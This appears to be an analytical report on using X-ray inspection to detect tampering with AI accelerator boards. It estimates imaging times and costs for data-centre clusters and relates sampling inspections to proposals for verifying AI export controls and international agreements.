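- The board measures 350 by 220 mm, and each 3D field covers both of its sides.
- The GPU packages are 80 mm wide and the CPU package is 65 mm wide.
- The memory sockets fill two areas of 60 by 90 mm, and the connectors fill a strip 30 mm deep along each short edge.
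- The detector is 3,000 pixels across, so a field is 30 mm wide with 10 µm voxels and 60 mm wide with 20 µm voxels.
- Handling and alignment take 10 seconds.

The middle case uses 3.2 seconds per field, the figure for Omron's first VT-X750. The fast case uses the coarser voxels and 2.2 seconds, roughly what the newer version needs. The slow case uses 9.6 seconds, three times the middle figure, because the thick board lets through about a third as much of the beam as an ordinary one.

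| What the machine images | Case | Fields | Time per field | Time per board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large packages, sockets and connectors | Fast, 20 µm | 24 | 2.2 s | 1 min |
| | Middle, 10 µm | 55 | 3.2 s | 3 min |
| | Slow, 10 µm | 55 | 9.6 s | 9 min |
| Whole surface | Fast, 20 µm | 24 | 2.2 s | 1 min |
| | Middle, 10 µm | 96 | 3.2 s | 5 min |
| | Slow, 10 µm | 96 | 9.6 s | 16 min |

Imaging only the important parts should take about 3 minutes, with a range of 1 to 9, and imaging the whole surface about 5 minutes, with a range of 1 to 16. In the fast case, with 60 mm fields, selective inspection saves no time because the packages and connectors are so spread out that imaging them takes as many fields as imaging the whole surface.

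The one check on the fast case is GÖPEL's machine at Limtronik, which inspected about 14 cm² per second including handling. At that rate, a board of this size would take just under a minute. But Limtronik's panel was probably much easier for X-rays to penetrate, and the resolution of the inspection is unknown. The middle case is a better guide for a factory looking for head-in-pillow defects, if the machine's X-ray tube is strong enough to make up for what the copper absorbs.

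Exposure time matters more than the board's exact size. If the board were 400 mm long instead of 350, whole-surface inspection would need 112 fields instead of 96, only 17% more, while the slow case takes almost three times as long as the middle case. Voxel size matters even more. With 5 µm voxels, the whole board would need 360 fields and take between 19 minutes and nearly an hour, though tall connectors might rule out that setting.

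An HGX system takes longer to inspect than the Strata board, but about as long per GPU. At 10 µm and 3.2 seconds per field, the baseboard needs 266 fields, or about 14 minutes. If its GPU modules are about the size of the Open Compute Project's, each needs 24 fields and takes a minute and a half, so all eight take nearly 12 minutes. The total is then about 26 minutes, or 3.2 minutes per GPU, compared with 2.6 for the Strata board.

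At 5 minutes per board, a machine that runs for 85% of a 22-hour day could image the whole surface of about 210 Strata boards, enough for almost six racks. In the slow case it could image about 72, enough for two racks.

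## Looking for unauthorised changes instead of bad solder joints

An inspector can use the same X-ray image to check whether each solder joint is sound and whether the board matches its design, with nothing added, removed or replaced.

AXI software measures only the joints listed in its program and checks them against set limits. If someone solders an extra component onto a bare patch of board, the machine may image it clearly and still pass the board, because the program doesn't cover that patch. To find the component, software has to compare the whole board with a reference image of a board known to be correct, and detect differences that nobody listed in advance.

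Bloomberg Businessweek drew attention to unauthorised changes to circuit boards in October 2018, when it reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server boards from the American company Supermicro. Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the story. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) retells it largely as fact but adds no evidence for it. The paper's review of inspection methods doesn't depend on the story being true. It points out that electrical tests miss any change that doesn't affect the connections and functions they test. Images can show such a change, but not what it does.

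### Comparing a board with its reference

*ChangeChip* (Fridman, Rusanovsky and Oren, 2021) describes a complete comparison method, with published code. Like most such methods, it starts by aligning the two images. The program finds distinctive points in each, pairs those that look alike, discards ambiguous pairs, and calculates the shift, rotation and stretch that best lay one image over the other. The alignment has to be precise. If a board 350 mm long is rotated by just 0.01 degrees, its far end is out of place by 61 µm, or six pixels at 10 µm per pixel. Every copper track there would then show up as two differences, one where it should be and one where it is.

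A single shift and rotation can't correct for bending. If part of a board sags by 0.5 mm, it appears about 0.23 mm out of place in a view slanted at 25 degrees. In a 3D image, the sagging part ends up in the wrong layer. *Advanced X-Ray Imaging Technologies For Heterogeneous 3D IC Package Metrology and Inspection* (Gelb, 2024), a set of slides from the X-ray microscope maker Sigray, shows a flat slice through a warped sample, with one layer at the centre and another at the edges. Software therefore has to cut each layer along the curve of the board and correct large packages separately. The correction should allow only shapes that a bent board can take, because software that can stretch the image freely can also smooth away a real difference.

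The next step evens out brightness. Fridman and colleagues consider it optional for X-ray images, which have no lamps or shiny reflections to cause trouble. But the output of an X-ray tube can drift, so some correction is still sensible. Edula, Badwe and Bagade (2026), in *RefDiffNet*, compare each pixel with the patch of 7 by 7 pixels around it:

normalised value = (pixel value − patch average) / patch standard deviation

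If one image is twice as bright as the other throughout, the normalised values come out the same.

The software can then subtract one image from the other. Edula and colleagues keep separate maps for extra and missing material, which makes the result easier to interpret. Fridman and colleagues compare small windows instead of single pixels because windows are less sensitive to noise. They sort the pixels into 16 groups by how the windows around them differ, rank the groups by the size of the difference and discard the lowest.

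This leaves a map of suspicious places. The threshold for flagging them has to be strict because one layer of a 350 by 220 mm board has 770 million pixels at 10 µm per pixel. If random noise follows a normal distribution and the software flags every pixel more than five standard deviations from the mean, it flags about 440 pixels per layer on a perfect board. Most of these are isolated, while a real component covers thousands of neighbouring pixels, so the software can ignore any patch below a minimum size.

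### How much difference is normal

With only one reference board, software can't tell which differences are normal. A set of good boards solves this by showing how much each place usually varies:

score = |measured value − average of the good boards| / standard deviation of the good boards

Suppose the edge of a solder ball varies by 15 µm from one good board to the next, and the edge of a copper track by 3 µm. Dividing a 20 µm displacement by this normal variation gives 1.3 for the ball, which is unremarkable, and 6.7 for the track, which warrants inspection.

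*Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging* (Weiss, 2025) describes learning such tolerances from photographs of 20 to 100 reference boards. Weiss works for Cybord, which sells inspection software. The reference and test images should also come from the same type of machine at the same settings. Flextronics found that two X-ray machines gave clearly different sizes for the same voids, so comparing images across those machines would have flagged unchanged voids.

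Good reference boards can be hard to get. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) points out that making them requires a trustworthy factory, and proposes checking a board's electrical impedance instead, which needs no reference board. Mehta and colleagues say that in many cases no reference board exists. Comparing a factory's boards with one another helps only if some are unaltered, because boards that all have the same change will match.

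The design files can fill this gap, since they show where every track and component should be. But they show an ideal board, without the normal variation in solder, so they work better for finding extra or missing parts than for judging small differences in shape. A buyer who wants to check boards against the design also needs to get the files from the manufacturer.

### Innocent differences

No two good boards are identical, and many differences between them have ordinary explanations:

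| Difference | What the X-ray image shows | What can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Solder shape | Wider or narrower joints, voids in new places | Normal variation between good boards |
| Substitute part | Different metal inside a component, or different terminals | List of approved suppliers |
| Board revision | Moved tracks, added or deleted components | Revision number and its design files |
| Rework | Uneven solder, a replaced part, sometimes a wire | Repair record for that board |

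Solder defects are a small part of the problem. A board with 15,000 joints has about five bad ones at the average rate in Oresjo's 2007 study, and the factory repairs most of those before the board leaves. But the other 14,995 joints also differ slightly from the reference. If one in 1,000 of them fell outside the learned tolerance, the board would have about 15 false flags from good solder alone. Bad joints are also familiar to inspectors and appear where they expect solder.

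Substitute parts and revisions cause a different kind of false alarm, because they affect whole batches at once. Suppose a buyer checks 1,000 boards, of which 200 have capacitors from a second approved supplier and another 30 have been repaired at the factory. If the reference set covers neither group, software could flag all 230, even though nobody has tampered with them. Adding boards with the second supplier's capacitors to the reference set would reduce this to 30. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on the factory's records as well as the X-ray machine.

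In Weiss's examples, the software flagged a microcontroller that met the electrical specification but came from a different manufacturer, and a Vishay component that the records listed as Panasonic because a supplier had mislabelled it. Weiss counts both as successes, and a company that wants to know exactly what is on its boards would agree, but someone looking for sabotage would have investigated both and found none. Other examples were more suspicious, including a wire that someone had added after production and a chip soldered on top of another. Even then, the images could not show whether these changes were repairs or attacks, and Weiss acknowledges that a person has to investigate.

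### Tests on real boards

Published tests of these methods are small, and most use photographs. Fridman and colleagues tested ChangeChip on 20 pairs of images with known changes, only two of which were X-ray pairs. The program found 87% of the changed pixels, and 80% of the pixels it flagged had changed.

These percentages are a poor guide to how the program performs on whole boards. The 218 pixels are harmless if they form a thin rim around the real change, but they are a false alarm if they form a separate patch elsewhere. Fridman and colleagues report that the program marked every change and produced significant noise on only one pair. That is encouraging, but every pair contained a change, so the test can't show how often the program would flag an unaltered board.

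Edula and colleagues trained neural networks to find defects in photographs of bare boards, with and without a reference image. The reference raised the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from 95.3% to 98.3% for one small network and from 94.4% to 97.8% for a larger one. But the networks learned from labelled examples of manufacturing defects, such as broken tracks and stray copper, so the study did not test whether they could detect kinds of change absent from their training.

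Weiss claims the best results, with under 0.5% false positives and under 1% missed anomalies, but doesn't say what these are percentages of. If 0.5% of boards are false positives, the software would wrongly flag one good board in 200. If it's 0.5% of components, a board with 1,000 components would have up to five false flags, and almost every board would need a manual check. The system relies on photographs, so it can't detect changes beneath packages.

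Most of the evidence for X-ray inspection comes from demonstrations. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) cites work showing that X-ray images can reveal security problems in boards. In *Stealth Attacks on PCBs*, Kabin, Schaeffner and colleagues (2024) altered boards and took optical and X-ray pictures to show how easy or hard the changes are to see. The security company Eclypsium compared X-ray images of an authentic USB cable and a suspect one and listed nine visible differences, including a heat-conducting pad under the chip, more solder on the connector and straighter components. The cables had different designs, so comparing them was much easier than finding one change on an otherwise identical board. The amount of solder and the alignment of components also vary between good boards.

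A demonstration shows that a change can be visible, but not how often an inspector would miss it or raise a false alarm. The same caution applies to the University of Florida's *supply chain compromise* (2018), where Mark Tehranipoor, the director of its hardware security institute, says the institute's system could have found the chip in Bloomberg's story in "seconds to minutes". The system combines optical scans, microscopy and X-rays. The review Tehranipoor co-wrote with Mehta two years later gives the time for a single X-ray image as hours, so the faster figure may cover only the optical scans.

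### Why the ppm figures do not carry over

Error rates for solder joints don't measure how well a machine detects unauthorised changes, because they count mistakes per joint at places it is already programmed to inspect. There is no similar count of the places where a board could have an unauthorised change. A machine that judged all 15,000 joints correctly could still pass a board with an extra component.

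Engineers measured the escape rates on accidental defects, such as joints that failed to fuse when a package warped. A deliberate change doesn't have to resemble any of these, and whoever made it may have tried to hide it. A machine that finds 98% of head-in-pillow joints may therefore find a much larger or smaller share of unauthorised changes.

Unauthorised changes are also rarer than bad solder joints. At 327 bad joints per million, a factory finds real defects every day and can use them to check its machine. An inspector looking for tampering may never see a real case, so almost every flag will be false, and operators may stop taking the flags seriously, as they do with solder joints. The factory can then check that the inspection works only by planting changes for it to find.

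A proper trial would need several hundred unaltered boards from different batches, with the usual mix of suppliers, revisions and repairs, and a smaller number of boards altered by a separate team. The inspectors should not know which boards are which, and should fix the software's limits before they start. The results should include:

- the share of unaltered boards that the software flags, and the share still under suspicion after a person has checked them;
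- the share of altered boards that the inspection misses, for each broad type of change;
- the time per board, including the manual checks.

The more altered boards the trial includes, the more tightly it can bound the miss rate. If inspectors find the change on all of 60 altered boards, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, compared with 1% for 300 boards. Testing more unaltered boards from a single batch would do little to improve the estimate of the false alarm rate, because they would all have the same parts and revision.

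*An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) describes software that could design the altered boards by taking a board design and generating many versions with malicious circuits added. Choosing from these would be fairer than letting the inspectors think up changes that they already know how to find. Someone would still have to build the boards, which would be expensive for accelerator boards. A cheaper trial could start with simpler boards, but its results might not hold for boards with much more copper.

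### What an image of the board can show

A production machine with 10 or 20 µm voxels can show an added or missing component, an added wire, or a rerouted copper track. Thick copper and cold plates make these changes harder to see, just as they make solder joints harder to see. Mehta and colleagues point out that X-rays alone can't identify a component. A camera can read the markings on top, so the two methods together show more than either alone.

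Finer images take much longer. In Gelb's slides, imaging an entire small development board at 8 µm took 20 scans and 12 hours, while a scan at 0.5 µm took three minutes because it covered only a tiny region of a board. Sigray sells the machine, but the difference is expected from the geometry. An inspector could therefore compare whole boards on a fast machine and recheck the flagged places on a laboratory one, much as Bernard recommends for solder joints.

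Neither scan would show the circuits inside a chip, because the smallest circuit features of a modern chip are hundreds of times smaller than a 10 µm voxel and silicon hardly absorbs X-rays. A board-level image shows the chip's outline and solder connections, but it can't show whether someone has changed the software stored in a memory chip.

Checking the circuits requires other methods. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) used a diamond sensor to image the magnetic fields of currents in test chips. On average, its neural network raised a false alarm in 3% of 24 tests on unaltered chips and missed 2% of 30 altered ones. Another 10% of all tests were lost to noise. The sensor covered only part of each chip, so a practical version would have to combine many images. Another approach compares images of a chip's internal layers with those of a chip known to be correct.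 According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), a good image of the layer with the finest contacts costs 16 times as much as one of a metal layer. Both methods examine one chip at a time, so they are unsuitable for checking every chip on a production line.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 announcement of a system that runs AI requests from Apple devices, says the company inventories each server's components and performs "high-resolution imaging" on them to protect against tampering. It does this at the factory, before sealing the server and activating a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. The server receives a certificate only after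 these checks, and Apple devices will not send data to a server without one.

The announcement doesn't mention X-rays, and "high-resolution imaging" could mean photographs, X-ray images or both. Apple also doesn't say what it compares the images with, how many differences it finds or how many turn out to be harmless. Apple designed the original servers and their chips, so it at least has the design files that an ordinary buyer may lack.

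The accounting firm EY audited Apple's controls over the preparation of these servers from May 2025 to April 2026 and found them effective. According to Apple's description in the report, each server must pass five checks, and staff from three separate Apple teams must take part before it gets a certificate. The checks are meant to confirm that the server arrived unchanged from the factory. This guards against tampering in transit, but a change made at the factory would pass unless the imaging or another check there caught it.

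The report's text doesn't mention imaging, X-rays or the outside observer, so the favourable opinion is not evidence that the imaging works. EY notes that controls can fail at a supplier or against a determined, well-resourced attacker. It did not examine the outside companies that run some of the data centres. EY wrote the report for Apple and certain customers and researchers, and says other readers may not rely on it. The previous year's report, which Apple (2025) also made available, describes the checks in almost the same words.

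Apple may give more detail elsewhere. Its security guide has a page called "Hardware Integrity", according to a contents list on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents.

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the hardware in use there, to which entries can be added but not removed. For the components that could leak user data, chips from at least two independent companies must attest to the software. The announcement does not mention imaging the boards. A ledger can show that a board is the one on record, but not whether anyone changed it before it was recorded.

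## Imaging every board in a cluster, or a random sample

A cluster is a group of accelerators in a data centre that work together on the same jobs. Suppose one has 100,000 accelerators on 50,000 boards. It would fill about 1,390 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, and the boards alone would draw about 240 MW. To check whether anyone has altered the boards, an inspector can X-ray all of them or a random sample. Once the boards have left the factory, the X-ray machines are a small part of the cost of either method, and most of it comes from taking servers apart, breaking some of them and leaving accelerators idle.

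### Machine time

A machine needs about 5 minutes to image the whole surface of an accelerator board, or about 15 if the thick copper forces it to triple its exposure times. Ten machines that run around the clock, and inspect boards for 85% of that time, would need:

| Time per board | Machine-hours for 50,000 boards | Days with ten machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 833 | 4 |
| 5 min | 4,167 | 20 |
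| 15 min | 12,500 | 61 |

An inspector can't save time by imaging only the large packages and connectors, because tampering could be anywhere on the board.

The racks also contain boards without accelerators, including network and management boards. At 198 modules per rack, the cluster has about 225,000 of these. Even at one minute each, imaging them would take another 3,750 machine-hours, nearly as long as imaging the accelerator boards. Leaving them out saves money but gives an attacker about 225,000 uninspected modules to target. The costs below are for the accelerator boards only.

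### What the imaging costs

Ten 3D machines cost $3.5 million to $9 million, at an estimated $350,000 to $900,000 each. If the machines are used for other work during the rest of the year, only part of that price counts toward the cost of the cluster. A $900,000 machine with a full schedule costs about $49 per hour of inspection, including maintenance and floor space, so 4,167 hours cost about $205,000. If one operator at $30 an hour looks after two machines, labour adds about $74,000.

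Someone also has to review the joints that the machines flag. With 15,000 joints per board, the cluster has 750 million joints. A false-call rate of 500 ppm would produce 375,000 false flags. Reviewing them at 10 seconds each would take about 1,040 hours and cost about $31,000. At 4,000 ppm, there would be 3 million false flags, which would take over 8,300 hours to review and cost $250,000.

The total in the base case is about $310,000, or $6 per board. Changing the assumptions gives:

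| Case | Total | Per board |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: 5 minutes, $900,000 machines, 500 ppm | $310,000 | $6 |
| $350,000 machines | $188,000 | $4 |
| 4,000 ppm of false calls | $529,000 | $11 |
| 15 minutes per board | $868,000 | $17 |
| 15 minutes and 4,000 ppm | $1.1 million | $22 |
| Ten machines bought for this job only, with no resale | $9.1 million | $182 |

Time per board matters more than the false-call rate here, because an inspector looking for tampering does not repair flagged joints. Cost depends most on whether the machines are also used for other work or are bought for a single cluster and then scrapped.

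The review cost is the least reliable number in the table because it covers only solder joints, and differences from a reference image take longer to resolve. If 20% of boards had substitute parts, another 3% had repairs, and software flagged them all, an engineer would have to check 11,500 boards against factory records. At 15 minutes a board and $60 an hour, that would take almost 2,900 hours and cost about $173,000. Reference images that covered the substitute parts would reduce the cost to about $23,000.

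All these sums are tiny compared with the price of the hardware. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, prices a GB300 NVL72, the previous generation of NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, at $3 million to $6.5 million. That is about $83,000 to $181,000 for every two GPUs, including their share of the rack's switches and cooling. At those prices, the cluster's racks cost about $4.2 billion to $9 billion. The base case is less than 0.01% of that, and even buying ten machines and scrapping them is only about 0.1 to 0.2%.

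### In the factory

The factory is by far the cheapest place to take the images, because the boards are already on a conveyor and nobody has attached the cold plates yet. If the factory builds 500 of these boards a day, three machines can image all of them at 5 minutes each. The factory may need those machines anyway to look for bad solder joints, in which case the tampering check adds only the cost of scanning the rest of the board and comparing the images.

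Storing 50 layers of 770 million pixels each, at two bytes per pixel, takes 77 GB per board and almost 4 petabytes for the whole cluster. With 20 µm voxels, there are a quarter as many pixels per layer and half as many layers, so the total falls to about half a petabyte.

An image taken at the factory can't show what happens to a board later. Another company may build the boards into trays and racks, which a carrier then moves to the data centre. A seal on each server, like the one Apple uses, can cover this period, but the buyer then depends on the seal as much as on the images.

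### On arrival

A Vera Rubin board arrives at the data centre covered by a cold plate. To get a clear X-ray image, a technician has to open the tray, remove the plate, clean off the liquid metal beneath it, and later reassemble everything and test for leaks. If this takes one hour per board at $60 an hour, the labour for 50,000 boards costs $3 million, about ten times as much as the imaging.

Breakage could cost even more. If technicians ruin one board in 1,000, the loss is 50 boards, worth $4.2 million to $9 million at the rack prices above. At one in 100, it is $42 million to $90 million. Both breakage rates and the hour of labour are guesses. A buyer could measure them on a few dozen boards before deciding whether to open the rest, and should also ask whether opening the trays voids the warranty.

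Leaving the plate on might be cheaper. With exposures eight times as long, a board takes about 41 minutes instead of 5. The machine time for the whole cluster then costs about $1.7 million, still less than the labour of removing the plates, though ten machines would need over five months. Software could use a reference image of a board with the same plate to subtract many of the stripes that the coolant channels cause. The liquid metal is harder to subtract because it spreads differently on every board. Only a trial could show how many changes would go undetected in such images.

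Delay can cost more than any of these expenses. If the whole cluster had to wait 20 days for ten machines to finish, the owner would lose 48 million accelerator-hours. The owner would do better to buy more machines. A hundred would cost $90 million at the higher price and finish in two days. Inspecting each delivery while technicians install the previous one would be cheaper still.

### In a running cluster

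Once the cluster is running, every hour a board spends out of its rack costs money. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives two early-December figures for the hourly rent of NVIDIA's previous-generation B200 GPU. The index provider Ornn puts it at $8.92, up from $6.38 three months earlier, and SemiAnalysis at $6.62, up from $5.52. List prices are similar. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly price for a B200 to $8.50 on 1 October, and for the newer B300 to $9.50, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

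If each accelerator is idle for one day, the cluster loses 2.4 million accelerator-hours, worth $15.9 million to $21.4 million at the two B200 index prices. One day is a reasonable allowance for taking a rack out of service. One X-ray machine can image the rack's 36 boards in three hours, but someone also has to shut the rack down, disconnect the coolant, open 18 trays, put them back and test the rack before it can run jobs again.

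Rental prices overstate the loss somewhat, because an idle accelerator uses less electricity and its owner may have spare capacity. Rental prices can also change quickly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus only weeks before the prices above. Rubin accelerators are newer than the B200 and should rent for more.

With an hour and a half of labour per board for the extra work in a live data centre, and one board in 1,000 broken, the three moments compare as follows:

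| Cost for 50,000 boards | In the factory | On arrival | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging and review | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Dismantling and refitting | None | $3 million | $4.5 million |
| Breakage | None | $4.2–9 million | $4.2–9 million |
| Idle accelerators | None | None, if it delays nothing | $15.9–21.4 million |
| Total | $0.3 million | $7.5–12.3 million | $25–35 million |

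Inspecting a running cluster therefore costs about 100 times as much as inspecting the same boards in the factory, but still only about 0.5% of what the racks cost. A government that thought the risk serious could afford it, but no data-centre owner would do it every year without a specific reason.

### Who takes the images

Inspecting boards in the factory is cheapest but requires the most trust, because the manufacturer runs the machine and could hide an altered board by sending the buyer an image of a different one. A buyer could guard against this by X-raying a few boards on arrival and checking that the voids in their solder match the images on file. The sizes and positions of the voids differ from board to board, so they work like a fingerprint. If a board's voids don't match, either someone has reheated its solder or the image belongs to another board.

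The same check would help against forged labels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment accusing three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro of smuggling servers to China. According to the charges, inspectors saw non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers after the real servers were gone. An X-ray image would probably expose such a replica, but so would switching it on, which is much cheaper. X-rays become useful when the fake is a working board with another board's serial number.

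When the inspector works for a foreign government, the owner has to trust the inspector too. Shavit (2023) suggests two arrangements in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for checking compliance with rules on AI training. Inspectors can visit the data centre, or the owner can remove storage drives and other sensitive parts and send the chosen chips to a neutral site. A neutral site suits X-ray inspection because the machines are heavy and both sides could examine them before use, but each board would be handled more and be away longer.

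An X-ray image reveals the layout of a server's board, but not the AI models or data on the server. The board's designer may want to keep the layout secret and is usually not the owner of the data centre, so an agreement between the owner and the inspector may not be enough.

Neither side should rely on the machine's verdict, because whoever controls its software could program it to ignore a particular component. The inspector can test for this by mixing in boards with known changes and by running some boards through a second machine of the same type that the other side controls.

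### How many boards to sample

Most of the cost falls away if the inspector checks only some of the boards. Suppose k boards in the cluster are altered and the inspector picks a share f of all boards at random. Each altered board has a chance of 1 − f of staying out of the sample, so the chance of picking at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the boards are altered, k is 500, and a random sample of about 300 boards, or 0.6% of the cluster, has a 95% chance of including at least one altered board. One machine could image those 300 boards in little more than a day. If only ten boards are altered, the same sample has about a 6% chance of including one, and the inspector would have to image 26% of the cluster to reach 95%.

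Picking an altered board is not enough, because the inspector also has to recognise the change. If imaging reveals a change with probability d, and this is independent from board to board, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − f·d)^k

| Altered boards | Sample for 95%, if imaging reveals every change | Sample for 95%, if it reveals half |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 600 |
| 100 | 1,480 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 12,900 | 25,900 |
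| 1 | 47,500 | Not possible |

Independence is a generous assumption. An attacker who alters 500 boards will probably make the same change to all of them. If that change is invisible at the machine's resolution, or sits behind thick copper, the inspector will miss it on every board. In that case the chance of success is closer to

P = d × (1 − (1 − f)^k)

where d is now the chance that this type of change is visible at all. If d is 50%, no sample can do better than 50%, and neither can an inspection of the whole cluster. Inspectors would then gain more from sending a few boards to a laboratory for finer scans than from sampling a few thousand more at the same resolution.

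False alarms matter less in a sample because there are fewer to investigate. If 3% of boards have had a legitimate repair that the reference images don't cover, and 1% have been altered, a sample of 300 would contain about nine repaired boards and three altered ones. An inspector can spend a day on each of these 12 boards, but not on each of the 2,000 that a full inspection would turn up.

An inspector can also repeat the sample. Drawing a fresh 300 boards every month gives about a 51% chance of picking at least one of ten altered boards within a year. This helps against an attacker who needs the altered boards to stay in place, but not against one who needs them for only a week.

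The number of altered boards an inspector should plan for depends on the attacker's goal. Hiding a large training run would mean altering thousands of accelerator boards, and a random sample is very likely to include at least one of them. An attacker who wants to steal data might need only one altered board in the right place, which the inspector has a good chance of finding only by imaging nearly every board.

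### Pulling a sample out of running racks

Three hundred boards chosen at random from 1,390 racks would come from about 270 racks. If removing a board idles only the four accelerators in its tray for a day, the lost time across the sample is worth $190,000 to $260,000. If it stops the whole rack, as it might when a job uses all 72 accelerators together, the total rises to $3.1 million to $4.2 million. Sampling 0.6% of the boards would then cost more than a tenth as much as inspecting all of them.

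Picking nine racks at random and inspecting all 324 boards in them would be much cheaper, with idle time costing $100,000 to $140,000. If the altered boards are scattered evenly through the cluster, this works about as well as picking individual boards. But if all 500 sit together in 14 racks, as they would if an attacker intercepted a single delivery, the sample has only about a 9% chance of including any of them, compared with 95% if boards are picked individually.

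Spare boards would reduce the idle time. A technician could swap the chosen tray for a spare and restart the rack within hours, without waiting for the inspection to finish. The spares would have to pass inspection too, or the owner could use them to bring in altered boards.

### What proposals for AI agreements ask of inspectors

Researchers have proposed inspecting AI hardware to enforce export controls and to check compliance with future agreements between countries. Most of these proposals concern where the chips are and what they compute, but several also rely on an inspector noticing that someone has tampered with a chip.

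Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure they stay there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as possible today, though labour-intensive. The same review describes a four-level scheme for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, who consider the top level, which includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of hardware samples, not yet technically or organisationally feasible. These ratings are compatible because an inspector can count servers without knowing whether anyone has altered them.

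Under Shavit's plan, each chip would keep a log of its work, and special firmware would stop the owner from falsifying it. An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat such protections, so inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for physical tampering. Shavit argues that most attacks on the hardware leave marks that are almost impossible to hide, especially if the chips come in tamper-evident packaging. That is plausible for a drilled lid or a broken seal. X-rays could help inspectors find changes beneath a package that they would otherwise have to remove.

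The plan also gives the number of chips to inspect. For an owner with 100,000 chips, these yearly samples give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. The last column adds the X-ray time at 5 minutes each, if every chip is on a different board:

| Size of training run | H100 GPUs needed to train it in a year | Chips inspected per year | X-ray time |
|---|---|---|---|
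| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 10 | 24,300 | 2,025 hours |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 82 | 2,980 | 248 hours |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 314 | 771 | 64 hours |
| Projected model with a trillion parameters | 4,030 | 60 | 5 hours |

A larger run uses more chips, so the inspector has to check fewer of them to catch it. Shavit estimates that catching runs of the third size anywhere in the world, among 10 million more powerful chips, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021.

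X-ray imaging would add little equipment to this plan. At 5 minutes per board, 232,000 boards take about 19,300 machine-hours a year. Three machines running around the clock could handle that; at 15 minutes per board, it would take eight. The boards would be spread over many countries, so the number of machines needed would depend on the number of inspection sites. An inspector who checks 1,000 chips a year spends about two hours on each, far longer than the scan takes.

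Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses almost the same sampling formula:

chips examined per year = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of chips in existence, M is the number needed for a serious violation, p is the desired chance of detection, and F is the number of rounds per year. With 500 altered boards out of 50,000 and a 95% chance of detection, one round requires examining 299 boards, which matches the result above. Baker applies the formula to a future with 2.5 billion chips, where a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 of them. A 90% chance of detection then requires 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year.

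Baker also estimates the cost of idle chips, which is probably the main concern, judging by the figures for a running cluster. The estimate assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day, a little more than one NVIDIA rack holds. Even if AI chips produced all of the world's economic output, the interruptions would cost 0.006% of it, about three times Baker's estimate for IAEA inspections of nuclear plants. Baker calls these calculations extremely rough. They also don't cover how an inspector would tell that a chip is intact. Baker lists secure and affordable ways to do this among the preparations any treaty would need.

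For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips for inspection. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check its serial number and look for signs of tampering. The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was in the right country when the request arrived. It also leaves little time to undo an alteration, and a hurried repair may leave uneven solder that is visible on X-rays.

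Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on owners to be small, because data centres already replace broken chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, the owner of a 100,000-GPU cluster would replace 450 a year, so 300 random requests would add considerably to the work. The comparison also suits older hardware better, because an H100 often sits on its own module, while a Vera Rubin board carries two GPUs and a CPU under one cold plate, so an owner would have to send the whole board to return one GPU. The proposal would lend owners spare chips from a government reserve, which would reduce idle time.

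X-raying the boards that come out for repair anyway would cost almost nothing extra. But these boards are not a random sample, because an owner hiding altered boards would never send them for repair.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a method that goes further than X-rays can, for a case where the inspector doesn't trust even the company that designed the chip. It involves taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer, scanning each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the circuits with the claimed design. The inspector would then have to check the design itself for hidden weaknesses. The method destroys every chip in the sample.

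It is also slow, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues propose working on many copies at once, stripping each down to a different layer, which would destroy 100 copies of a 100-layer chip. At the rack prices above, 100 GPUs are worth $4.2 million to $9 million, although bare chips would cost less. An inspector could limit the damage by scanning only the part of the chip that handles security.

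A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would permanently place inspectors in declared clusters to check how the chips are used. If the inspectors could not get enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and the inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The shutdown would remove the largest cost of inspecting a running cluster, which is the computing time lost while accelerators are out of their racks. For the 50,000 boards in the example, the total cost would fall from $25–35 million to about $9–14 million, most of it for labour and breakage.

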